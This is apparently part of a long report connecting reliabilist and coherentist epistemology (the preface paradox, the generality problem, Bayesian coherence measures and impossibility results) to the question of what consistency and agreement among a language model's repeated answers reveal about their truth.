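Goldman treats reliability as a tendency, so he assigns it to types of process, which can be repeated, and not to particular episodes. Accuracy differs in that a single set of answers can have it. He leaves open whether the tendency is just how often the process actually produces true beliefs in the long run or also includes what would happen in similar circumstances.

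Accuracy on a sample is evidence of reliability, but luck can make a process score better or worse than its reliability would suggest. A process that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets five unrelated yes-or-no questions all right about 77% of the time. Tossing a coin does so about 3% of the time. A perfect score is therefore about 25 times as likely from the first process as from coin tossing, but coin tossing is still an unreliable method when it happens to get all five right.

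The difference between judging processes and judging sets is clearest in the *preface paradox*. An author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Suppose it has 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true independently of the others. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The author has excellent grounds for each statement and even better grounds for believing that at least one is false. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true together, so the author's beliefs are inconsistent even though each one is reasonable.

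The lottery example had the same structure, but some philosophers resist it by denying that anyone should believe outright that a particular ticket will lose. That reply is less attractive here, because the author's beliefs are ordinary well-researched claims. Restoring consistency also creates problems. Dropping the admission in the preface means giving up the belief most likely to be true. If the author instead drops one of the 1,000 statements, the remaining beliefs imply that the dropped statement is false, which has a probability of only about 1%.

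For a process reliabilist, each of the 1,001 beliefs can be justified, because each can come from a reliable process. But under the second clause, the belief that all 1,000 statements are true is also justified if it is deduced from the separate statements, although it is almost certainly false. The deduction is perfectly reliable in the conditional sense, because its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. In a footnote, Goldman acknowledges a related problem with long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving truth, the chance that all of them do falls below one half after 69 steps. He replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing such cases, and that a more ambitious theory could strengthen the clauses.

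The preface paradox also arises when testing models. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a reliability of 99%, and a tester then asks whether all of them are correct. The right reply is almost certainly "no", but it is inconsistent with the 1,000 answers taken together, so the model would get a better mark for consistency by replying "yes". As with the lottery, asking for probabilities avoids this conflict.

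### Reliability for probabilities

Reliabilism needs a different measure of reliability for credences, because a credence of 60% is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two candidates, the average Brier score and calibration. Jeff Dunn and Weng Hong Tang object to the Brier score because it penalises justified uncertainty. Someone who sees a vague silhouette may be right to have a credence of 60% that it is a horse. But a process that always gives 60%, and is right to do so, scores barely better than one that always gives 50%.

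Calibration avoids this problem, but credences can be perfectly calibrated without fitting the evidence for each claim, as the 40% answers about Nairobi showed. Dunn replies that a reliable process must also be calibrated across similar situations that might have arisen, which rules out a lucky match. Tang would add that each credence must be based on a ground that gives the claim a probability close to that credence.

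Whether reliability and coherence are connected depends on which of these measures we use. If we measure reliability by the Brier score, de Finetti's result means that a process that produces incoherent credences is always less reliable than it could be. This doesn't follow if we measure reliability by calibration, because the 40% answers were calibrated but incoherent.

### Which process?

Every belief results from a process that fits many descriptions, so reliabilists need to say which description counts. This is the *generality problem*. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. She has used vision, but she has also used perception, identified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and formed a belief indoors during the day. Because she was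 looking through glass, she has also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction. The processes that fit these descriptions differ widely in how often they lead to true beliefs.

A language model's answers raise the same problem. Suppose a model gives the correct answer that Nairobi is in Africa. The figures below are invented, but any real model would have a similar spread.

| Description of the process | Share of answers that are true |
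|---|---|
| Answering this exact prompt under identical conditions | 100% |
| Answering this question in any wording | 80% |
| Answering questions about capital cities | 97% |
| Answering questions about geography | 90% |
| Answering any factual question with this model | 75% |
| Answering any factual question with any language model | 60% |

*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011), following Feldman, explains how a description of a process can be too narrow or too broad. If a type is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is completely reliable when the belief is true and completely unreliable when it is false, so reliability becomes the same as truth. The first row comes close to this, because a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt is either always right or always wrong. If a type is too broad, it groups together beliefs that clearly differ in how justified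 they are. For example, the type "any factual question" assigns the same reliability to an answer about the location of Nairobi and an answer about the length of an obscure river.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must select the relevant type by a principle rather than case by case, yield reliabilities that match plausible judgements about which beliefs are justified, and not rely on some other theory of justification. They considered answers drawn from common sense, science and conversational context, and concluded that the prospects were "worse than bleak".

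Some philosophers look to psychology to specify the process behind a belief. James Beebe proposed starting with the information-processing procedure that produced the belief and dividing it until further division no longer affects how often it yields truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' reply that this either fails to pick out a single type or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true. The second outcome seems hard to avoid for a model with random sampling switched off, because its prompts can always be divided further into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Jack Lyons's more recent version specifies the procedure together with the factors that systematically affect it, such as lighting for vision. For a model, the obvious counterparts would be wording, sampling temperature and earlier text.

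Another group looks at how people ordinarily describe how beliefs are formed. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people overwhelmingly name objects at a middle level of generality, saying "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Olsson suggests that people may settle on types of process in much the same way, which would make the generality problem partly a matter for experiment. Martin Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters had reached them. Their estimates of reliability also correlated with their judgements about justification. This would probably work less well for chatbots, because people have not had as long to settle on descriptions as specific as "she saw it" or "he guessed", and "the model answered" covers recall, calculation and guesswork alike.

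A third reply is that every theory has this problem. Juan Comesaña argues that rival theories must explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, and that they will then face the same difficulty. In later work, Goldman compares the case to watching a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots. A spectator can see that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it.

This last reply is nearly good enough for measurement. A tester has to state which process a score describes and use the same process for accuracy and coherence, but doesn't have to find the one description that settles whether a belief is justified. The choice of process makes a practical difference. When Faghih and colleagues reworded their questions, average accuracy barely changed, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong. Reliability was therefore stable for the process of answering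 the whole collection of questions, but often not for the process of answering a given question.

At that narrower level, the formula for independent errors applies to the wordings of a single yes-or-no question. Two wordings drawn at random agree equally often whether 80% or 20% of the wordings get the right answer. The rate of agreement therefore shows how far reliability is from one half, but not whether it is above or below.

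### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour, who became a leading defender of coherentism, argued in 1980 that a reliable source is not enough to justify a belief. In his example, Norman has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but nothing else Norman believes or experiences supports it. Norman seems unjustified to BonJour, apparently because the belief lacks some connection with the rest of his beliefs.

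The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by comparing their sources with mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles the bad processes, so people call Norman unjustified even when the story stipulates that his power works. This explains why people make that judgment without implying that they are right. Lyons argues that beliefs not based on inference are justified only if they come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's power seems to have appeared from nowhere, so it would not meet this condition. Comesaña adds a requirement that the believer have some evidence, which can include experiences as well as beliefs.

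Goldman also suggested that Norman's other beliefs might count against his clairvoyant one. The idea goes back to a case in Goldman's original paper, in which a man's parents tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. The memories are accurate, but he has every reason to trust his parents, and he goes on believing the memories anyway. Goldman judges these beliefs unjustified and adds to the theory the condition that no other reliable process available to the believer, such as taking proper account of evidence he already has, would have led him to give up the belief.

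For a reliabilist who accepts this condition, a belief can lose its justification by conflicting with other beliefs, but it doesn't need their support. Norman's case was meant to show that more is needed. But Lyons and Comesaña can each explain what is wrong in Norman's case without requiring support from other beliefs, so the case is better evidence that reliability is insufficient than that coherence is the missing requirement.

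### Giving coherence a role

Some reliabilists give coherence a positive role. Sosa's theory replaces reliable processes with competences, which are dispositions to reach the truth. A belief is "apt" if it is correct because the believer exercised such a competence, and Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a coherent view of one's own beliefs and their sources, from which one can see that the belief is apt. On this view, Norman could have animal knowledge of where the President is, but not reflective knowledge.

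People can only build such a view by using the faculties they want to vouch for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds no completely satisfactory solution to this problem. The circularity is plain in an example from *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* (Fleisher 2019), where a fortune teller relies on what he sees in his crystal ball to defend the claim that crystal balls are reliable. It is subtler in an example by Jonathan Vogel. Whenever Roxanne's fuel gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. It really is reliable, so each step seems to meet Goldman's conditions, even though she has never checked the gauge against anything else.

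Fleisher proposes that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable method that coheres enough with the believer's other methods. Two methods cohere to the extent that they tend to produce the same beliefs, or beliefs that support each other, about the same times. People know that crystal balls don't work because the predictions conflict with what they later see and hear. Al and Roxanne never make such a comparison, so their conclusions are unjustified. Fleisher's proposal concerns coherence between methods, whereas traditional coherentism concerns coherence between beliefs.

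Most coherence tests for language models use only one source. Asking a model whether it is reliable is Al's procedure. Asking it the same question 20 times is better, since the answers might disagree, but they all still come from the same model. Comparing its answers with a search, a calculation or a measurement comes closer to what Fleisher has in mind. A second language model is a less independent check if it was trained on much the same text.

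Goldberg (2012), in *A Reliabilist Foundationalist Coherentism*, argues that one version of process reliabilism partly vindicates coherentism. There is a straightforward way for a reliabilist to take coherence seriously, which is to treat checking for it as part of the process that forms a belief. Suppose a model's answers are true with probability a, and a tester accepts only those that pass a coherence check. If a share s of the true answers pass and a share f of the false ones, then

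reliability of accepted answers = as / (as + (1 − a)f).

With a = 80% and s = 95%, accepted answers are 95% reliable if 20% of the false answers pass, and 88% reliable if half of them do. If false answers pass as often as true ones, reliability stays at 80%. If they pass more often, accepting only coherent answers lowers it.

In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's finance experiment, a check for high agreement would pass about 93% of the correct answers and 60% of the incorrect ones. It would therefore raise reliability only from 91.3% to 94.2% and discard about a tenth of the answers.

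For a reliabilist, then, the value of a coherence check depends on the gap between s and f. Running the check does not require an answer key, but measuring the gap does, and a gap measured on finance questions may not hold for medical ones.

### Do language models know things?

Philosophers who discuss language models often grant them some reliability and ask what else knowledge requires. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models have something close to reliabilist justification but no reflective justification, because they pass on information that people have already worked out reasons for without possessing those reasons. Hila mainly worries that users may stop trying to understand a subject once a machine reliably gives them correct answers about it.

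Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, examines how errors are discovered. A text-trained model inherits the effects of past correction, because scientists, editors and witnesses corrected much of the text it was trained on. But once training ends, a new fact can't affect its answers unless something supplies it, such as a search, a sensor or a program that runs the model's code. Reynolds compares two sources for the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. One is a calibrated laboratory test, and the other is a model that produces the number because it is typical of such reports. The statement means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to find out if it is false.

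In Reynolds's account, coherence is one of several routes to the truth, along with records, measurement, perception and practical success. Reynolds predicts that each will help with some problems more than others. Checking a model's answers against each other should help most when the problem is a lack of coherence, and access to documents should help most when the problem is a missing record. Evidence that every remedy helped equally with every task would count against the account. The experiments have yet to be done, but the account gives a good reason not to expect coherence checks to repair every kind of error.

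*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, respond to evidence. Both confidence and accuracy were high when the prompt contained correct, relevant evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both, although it should have made no difference. When we report how reliable such models are, we therefore have to specify what else was in the prompt, so the generality problem arises here too.

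Whether a model knows something also depends on the definition of knowledge, and some definitions include coherence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things at present. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether models could know things in principle, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

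The researchers also turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into possible tests. None is process reliabilism, although one requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, which is related to Sosa's approach. Another defines knowledge as true belief, but counts a model as believing a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that implies its negation. The researchers tried this definition on a small model, Llama-3-8B, which answered correctly that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also answered that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model didn't know that they are. It did know this by a definition that requires a justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

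The verdict is harsh, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is a normal way to say that mammals generally don't. The preface paradox raises a more serious objection to the definition. If the definition lets us combine beliefs, as the platypus test does, then the author's admission of error and any 999 of the book's 1,000 statements together imply that the remaining statement is false. The author would therefore believe none of the statements, and so know none of them, although about 990 are true and well supported. Leaving out the preface would remove this obstacle to knowing them.

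## Does coherence make a set of beliefs more likely to be true?

Reliabilists think a coherence check is useful only if it screens out false beliefs. Coherentists think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If coherentists are right, the coherence of a model's answers is a reason to believe them even without an answer key.

### Justifying a whole system

Coherentism can be understood as a response to a puzzle about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Lucy, who believes she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are other beliefs, such as that she did well before and has prepared. Those beliefs need reasons too, but the chain can't go on forever, because nobody has infinitely many beliefs. Foundationalists think it ends in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, but they have had trouble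 finding enough of these. The chain could also go in a circle, but if Lucy defends C with B, B with A, and A with C, she has given no reason for any of them.

In a 1985 book, Laurence BonJour argued that the whole system of beliefs is justified first, by being coherent enough, and that a single belief is justified because it belongs to such a system. He therefore rejected the assumption that justification runs along a chain of beliefs. But an otherwise coherent system could include a stray belief that nothing else in it supports, so a belief should also have to contribute to the system's coherence to be justified.

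BonJour meant what this report calls systematic coherence, and gave five criteria for it:

1. A coherent system must be logically consistent.
2. Its coherence rises with its probabilistic consistency, so it should contain few beliefs that it also treats as very improbable.
3. Its coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs.
4. Its coherence falls if it divides into parts with few connections between them.
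5. Its coherence falls if it contains anomalies that it can't explain.

The Peru sheet does well on all five. The unrelated mistakes about Nairobi, copper and *Hamlet* meet the first criterion but not the third.

BonJour's criteria are hard to turn into a score, partly because he gave no rule for combining them. If one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, it is unclear which is more coherent. The third criterion also favours large systems, which can have more connections. Dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs would correct for size, but BonJour's list doesn't include this correction.

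### Coherent fiction

The *isolation objection* is that coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to each other, so it gives no reason to think that they match the world. A good novel, for example, can be more coherent than real life. The *alternative systems objection* is that any coherent system has rivals that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. The Kenya and Peru sheets are an example. If coherence were enough for justification, someone who believed either sheet would be justified, and justification would be a poor sign of truth.

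Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour's "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs come to us without inference, like the belief that it is raining when we look out of the window. He required a system of beliefs to include laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of these beliefs. A novel doesn't meet this requirement. Someone who believed the Peru sheet and then visited Nairobi would keep acquiring beliefs about Kenyan banknotes and road signs, and would struggle to explain them. Susan Haack compares justification to solving a crossword, where an entry has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. In these terms, the answers on the Peru sheet fit each other but not their clues.

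This reply makes the theory more plausible but gives coherence a smaller role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many such theories count as *weak foundationalism*, in which coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some independent support. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, suspects that the theory's link to truth comes entirely from BonJour's requirement about observation. The reply also applies poorly to a language model that answers from memory, because the model makes no new observations that could conflict with a coherent mistake.

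### Agreeing witnesses

The best argument that coherence indicates truth comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In 1946 he asked readers to imagine several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. They could have told many different false stories, so they would be unlikely to agree on one by chance, but they would be expected to agree if they were telling the truth.

Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a robbery. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise names one of the other nine at random, which gives each innocent suspect a probability of 0.5/9, or about 0.056. If the witness names Steve, the probability that Steve did it is

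(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.056) = 0.5.

If a second, independent witness also names Steve, it is

(0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.056²) = 0.9.

A third agreeing witness would raise the probability to 0.99. Even when witnesses are right only 20% of the time, two who agree raise it to 0.36, and five raise it to 0.87.

The argument requires the reports to be independent, meaning that once we know who did it, one report gives no further information about the other. If the second witness copies the first, the probability that Steve is guilty stays at 0.5, because the second report would have named him whether or not he did it. Independent reports can still be correlated. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the second witness will name Steve is 10%, and it rises to 28% once the first has named him, because Steve is now more likely to be guilty.

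The witnesses must also be somewhat reliable individually. If they choose among all ten suspects at random, two agreeing reports leave the probability that the suspect they name is guilty at 0.1. If they name the culprit only 5% of the time, which is worse than chance, two agreeing reports lower it to about 0.02. Agreement therefore supports a claim only if the sources are at least partly independent and each is somewhat reliable.

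Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. If two witnesses who are each right 60% of the time name the same suspect out of ten, the probability that they are right is 0.95. With only two suspects it is 0.69, because two mistaken witnesses then always name the same person, just as two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

Lewis thought that agreement between reports could support a claim only if each report had some initial credibility. BonJour argued that Lewis's own example worked without it, as long as the witnesses were independent. Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that BonJour was wrong on the usual definitions, and Olsson generalised the proof. A report that is useless on its own is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If two such reports are independent, the pair is also equally likely either way, so their agreement is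 not evidence for the claim.

BonJour's defenders have questioned these definitions. William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that each report, taken alone, leaves its claim with a probability of 0.5. Our first witness's report meets that condition, and adding a second raised the probability to 0.9. But the first report had already raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, so it gave some support by itself. Huemer now rejects his earlier argument and has proposed different definitions, on which coherence can add support that no single report gives. He has shown that this can happen, but not that it always happens when his conditions hold.

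### Two measures of mutual support

Lewis called a set of claims coherent if each becomes more probable when we assume the rest. Olsson describes a town where all and only students like parties, and all and only people in their eighties watch birds. The claims that a suspect is a student, likes parties, is in their eighties and watches birds meet Lewis's definition, because each follows from another claim in the set. But the first two claims fit badly with the last two, because very few people in the town are both students and in their eighties. Lewis's definition also doesn't allow for degrees of coherence.

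Philosophers have since proposed many measures that do. The two best known start from the probability that all the claims are true. Tomoji Shogenji divides this by what it would be if the claims were unrelated, and David Glass and Olsson divide it by the probability that at least one claim is true:

Shogenji = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Glass–Olsson = P(A and B) / P(A or B).

A Shogenji score of 1 means that the claims are unrelated, and higher scores mean that they support each other. Glass–Olsson scores run from 0 to 1. Both scores use probabilities to measure how well claims fit together. They assume probabilistic coherence rather than measuring it.

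The table applies both to the ten suspects, using names from Olsson's examples.

| First report | Second report | Probability that both are true | Shogenji | Glass–Olsson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Steve | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Steve | Martin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, only Steve fits both reports and five suspects fit at least one, so the Glass–Olsson score is 0.1/0.5. The reports in the first two rows agree completely, so both rows score 1. Shogenji's measure gives a higher score to agreement on one person than to agreement on three. Olsson suggests that the Glass–Olsson measure captures how far reports agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking the agreement is.

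The Glass–Olsson and Shogenji measures can also rank sets in opposite orders. In an example from *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023), two witnesses report that Mr A and Ms B both went to a party. In one version, both people usually go to parties, but Ms B tends to avoid Mr A. In the other, both rarely go, but Ms B likes Mr A's company. With the paper's probabilities, the Glass–Olsson score is 0.55 when she avoids him and 0.26 when she likes him, while the Shogenji scores are 0.95 and 3.6 respectively. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit together better when she likes him. They propose a measure that compares the actual overlap between claims with the overlap they would have if they were unrelated, which gives 0.93 and 4.2 respectively. Philosophers have not agreed on a best measure, and some candidates are impractical for a long list of answers. For example, a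 measure that compares every pair of non-overlapping subsets needs more than 1.7 billion calculations for 20 claims.

All these measures need probabilities for the claims, and the choice of probabilities can affect the scores more than whether the claims are true. Suppose someone thinks Nairobi is equally likely to be in any of the 193 member states of the United Nations, of which 54 are in Africa and 12 in South America. The claims that Nairobi is in Kenya and that it is in Africa then have a Shogenji score of 193/54, or 3.6, and a Glass–Olsson score of 1/54, or 0.02. The claims that it is in Peru and that it is in South America score 16.1 and 0.08. The false pair is more coherent on both measures only because South America has fewer countries. Someone who is certain that Nairobi is in Kenya can't score the false pair, since both formulas become zero divided by zero. A tester using these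 measures without an answer key therefore has to know how the claims are related while treating their truth as open.

### The detective's extra belief

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, retells their example. A detective believes that a man called Dunnit had a motive for murder and that several credible witnesses saw him commit it. But another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that this witness saw Dunnit's identical twin, and concludes that Dunnit committed the murder.

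The enlarged set of beliefs is more coherent, because the twin explains the anomaly. But adding a claim can't raise the probability that all the claims in a set are true, and it lowers that probability unless the new claim is already certain given the others. Klein and Warfield concluded that more coherence does not mean a higher probability of truth.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this compares the wrong probabilities, because the detective gets the extra beliefs from evidence, and that evidence should count. Suppose that our first witness names Steve, which gives a probability of 0.5 that he did it. A laboratory then reports that Steve's gun fired the shot. Assume there is a 99% chance that his gun fired it if he is guilty and a 1% chance if he isn't. Assume also that the laboratory is as reliable as the witness, so it is nine times as likely to make this report if the gun fired the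 shot as if it didn't. Before any reports, the probability that Steve is guilty and his gun fired the shot was 0.099, slightly less than the 0.1 for his guilt alone. Given both reports, it is 0.89, so the larger set is now much more likely to be entirely true than the smaller one was on the witness's word.

The reply works for the detective only because there is new evidence. If a language model contradicts itself and then invents a twin to reconcile its answers, it has no new source for that claim. The story becomes more coherent, but it now includes another claim that might be false and has no added support, so Klein and Warfield's objection applies in full.

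### Why no measure tracks truth in every case

A fairer test of coherence would compare sets of claims from independent, partly reliable sources, with the same reliability for both sets. A coherence measure passes if the set that scores higher on it is always more likely to be true, given the sources' reports. Philosophers call such a measure *truth-conducive*. Two results show that no informative coherence measure is truth-conducive.

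*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three claims. Before any reports come in, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how the remaining 95% is spread.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
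| Chance that all are true, given reports from better sources | 61% | 65% |
| Chance that all are true, given reports from worse sources | 17% | 15% |

The better sources are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and the worse sources are twice as likely. With good sources, two mistakes in three reports are rare, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in Set 1. With poor sources, two mistakes are a serious possibility, and that counts heavily against Set 2. If x is how likely a source is to report a false claim relative to a true one, and a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the first four percentages in a column, then

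chance that all are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

A coherence score that depends only on the probabilities of the claims must rank the sets the same way whatever the sources are like. Ranking Set 1 higher is wrong with the better sources, and ranking Set 2 higher is wrong with the worse ones.

The result needs four assumptions: coherence is a property of sets of any size, it depends only on the probabilities of the claims, any two sets can be ranked by it, and more coherence means a higher probability of truth if other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked, because some sets may not be comparable. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out that their example is also compatible with a measure that scores the two sets equally.

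Olsson's own proof uses two witnesses who give identical reports. Each either saw the robbery and tells the truth, or saw nothing and guesses. The probability that a guessing witness makes a given claim equals the claim's initial probability, which is 10% for "Steve" and 30% for "Steve, Martin or David". If each witness has a 5% chance of having seen the robbery, two reports of "Steve" have a 21% chance of being true and two reports of "Steve, Martin or David" have a 37% chance. If each witness has a 60% chance of having seen it, the order reverses, with figures of 97% and 94%. A coherence measure that gives the two pairs of reports different scores must therefore rank them wrongly in one of the two cases. Olsson proves the same for agreement on claims of any initial probability, so a truth-conducive measure would have to give every case of complete agreement the same score.

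The Glass–Olsson measure does this, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the measure provides no information about such cases. It also fails in other cases. Suppose two people report that a die landed on one, while in a second group 99 people report this and one more reports that it landed on one or two. The second group scores 0.5 on the measure and the first scores 1, but the second group's reports are much better evidence that the die landed on one.

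One reply is that other things weren't equal. Bovens and Hartmann gave their two sets the same initial chance of being entirely true, but some critics would hold more constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if too much is held constant, coherence would indicate truth by definition.

### A fallible sign

These theorems show that a more coherent set of beliefs isn't guaranteed to be more probable, but it could still be more probable in most cases. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (Angere 2007) defends this weaker claim with computer simulations, where it held for almost all the established measures of coherence. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere 2008) treats the measures as rules of thumb for people with partial knowledge. When people know very little, the measures work about equally well, and using the initial probability that all the claims are true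 works about as well. The differences between the measures grow as people learn more.

Hartmann and Trpin used simulations to test how well four measures of coherence separate entirely true sets of claims from sets containing a falsehood. They generated random sets of two to seven claims, along with evidence that was always true and made each claim more probable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the measures' average scores ranged from roughly 0.56 to 0.72. That is clearly better than chance, but at 0.7, a randomly chosen true set is more coherent than a randomly chosen false one only about 70% of the time. The simulations also assume a link between the claims and true evidence, which Hartmann and Trpin included because fairy tales are coherent too. According to the isolation objection, coherence can't supply this link.

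Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, suggest that coherence may instead be evidence that the sources are reliable. Suppose that each of our two witnesses has a 50% chance of having seen the robbery and otherwise guesses. If both name Steve, the chance that a given witness saw it rises to 85%. If both say only "Steve, Martin or David", it rises to 68%. More specific agreement is better evidence of reliability for any starting chance that is neither 0% nor 100%, and Shogenji's measure also ranks the more specific pair as more coherent. This match between coherence and evidence of reliability holds in simple cases like this one, but Schubert later proved that no coherence measure has it in general.

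### Many answers from one model

Lewis's argument requires witnesses whose reports are independent given the facts. Twenty answers from one language model don't meet this requirement, because even answers from separate conversations share the model's training. If the model has learned a mistake, one wrong answer makes the same wrong answer more likely next time. Bovens and Hartmann similarly say that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

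Even a small chance that witnesses share a source can undo the effect of their agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the witnesses in the earlier example, who are each right half the time, are all repeating one rumour, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The rumour is no more reliable than a single witness.

| Number of witnesses, all naming Steve | Probability that Steve did it, if they are certainly independent | Probability with a 10% chance of a shared rumour |
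|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.61 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.50 |

Each witness after the second who also names Steve makes his guilt less likely. Ten independent witnesses as reliable as these would all name the culprit only about one time in a thousand, so when all ten agree, the rumour is by far the best explanation. Their ten reports are then no stronger evidence of his guilt than one report. Much the same applies to a model that gives the same answer every time to a kind of question it gets right only half the time.

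Agreement can still help to distinguish knowledge from guessing, as Olsson and Schubert's idea suggests, because guesses tend to vary. But a misconception that the model learned in training also produces stable answers, so agreement can't distinguish it from knowledge. Asking different questions doesn't solve this, because one false belief can produce a set of answers that support each other, as on the Peru sheet.

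In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated people using coherence to decide which evidence to accept. The simulated agents learned how clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass are related. Some accepted all the evidence, while others rejected any batch that would make their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting such batches helped when errors in the evidence were random and frequent, especially if the agents' beliefs were fairly accurate to begin with. When some of the evidence was biased in a consistent direction, rejecting batches did not help in any of the 48 combinations of settings shown for this example, and it nearly always made the agents' beliefs slightly less accurate. In some runs, the agents who rejected evidence moved away from the truth while those who accepted everything moved towards it.

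Physicists who doubted results that conflicted with accepted beliefs have been both right and wrong. In 2011, they doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it conflicted with established theory, and a faulty cable connection turned out to have caused the result. But after Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the charge of the electron in 1913, physicists spent decades discounting better measurements that disagreed with it. A model's learned misconceptions are more like the Millikan case, because the answers that agree with them are wrong in the same direction.

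Agreement with a separate source, such as search results or a model that makes different errors, would be stronger evidence of truth than agreement among one model's own answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if both come from the same training.

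## What does agreement across repeated and reworded questions show?

Asking a model the same question again is the simplest test of coherence. It requires no answer key, and the tester doesn't have to know how different questions are related. But answers from one model may all repeat the same error, so it is unclear how strong their agreement is as evidence that they are correct.

### From answers to a score

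A tester asks a question many times in separate conversations, or in several wordings or languages, and then groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false answers, uses the common rule that two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Nairobi is in Kenya" and "Kenya is the country Nairobi is in" therefore share a group. The rule separates "Nairobi is in Kenya" from "Nairobi is in Africa" because the second doesn't imply the first, even though a coherent speaker could give either answer.

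The last step is to score the spread. Suppose 20 answers fall into a group of 18 and a group of 2. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, of which 153 lie within the large group and 1 within the small one, so pairwise agreement is 154/190, or 81%. The other common score is entropy. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of positions, here 1.38.

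| How the 20 answers split | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 90% | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 18 and 2 | 81% | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 18, 1 and 1 | 81% | 0.39 | 1.48 |
| 10 and 10 | 47% | 0.69 | 2 |
| All different | 0% | 3.00 | 20 |

These scores don't depend on which group is right. Accuracy on the question is 90% if the 18 answers are correct and 10% if the 2 are, but the entropy is 0.33 either way. Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples.

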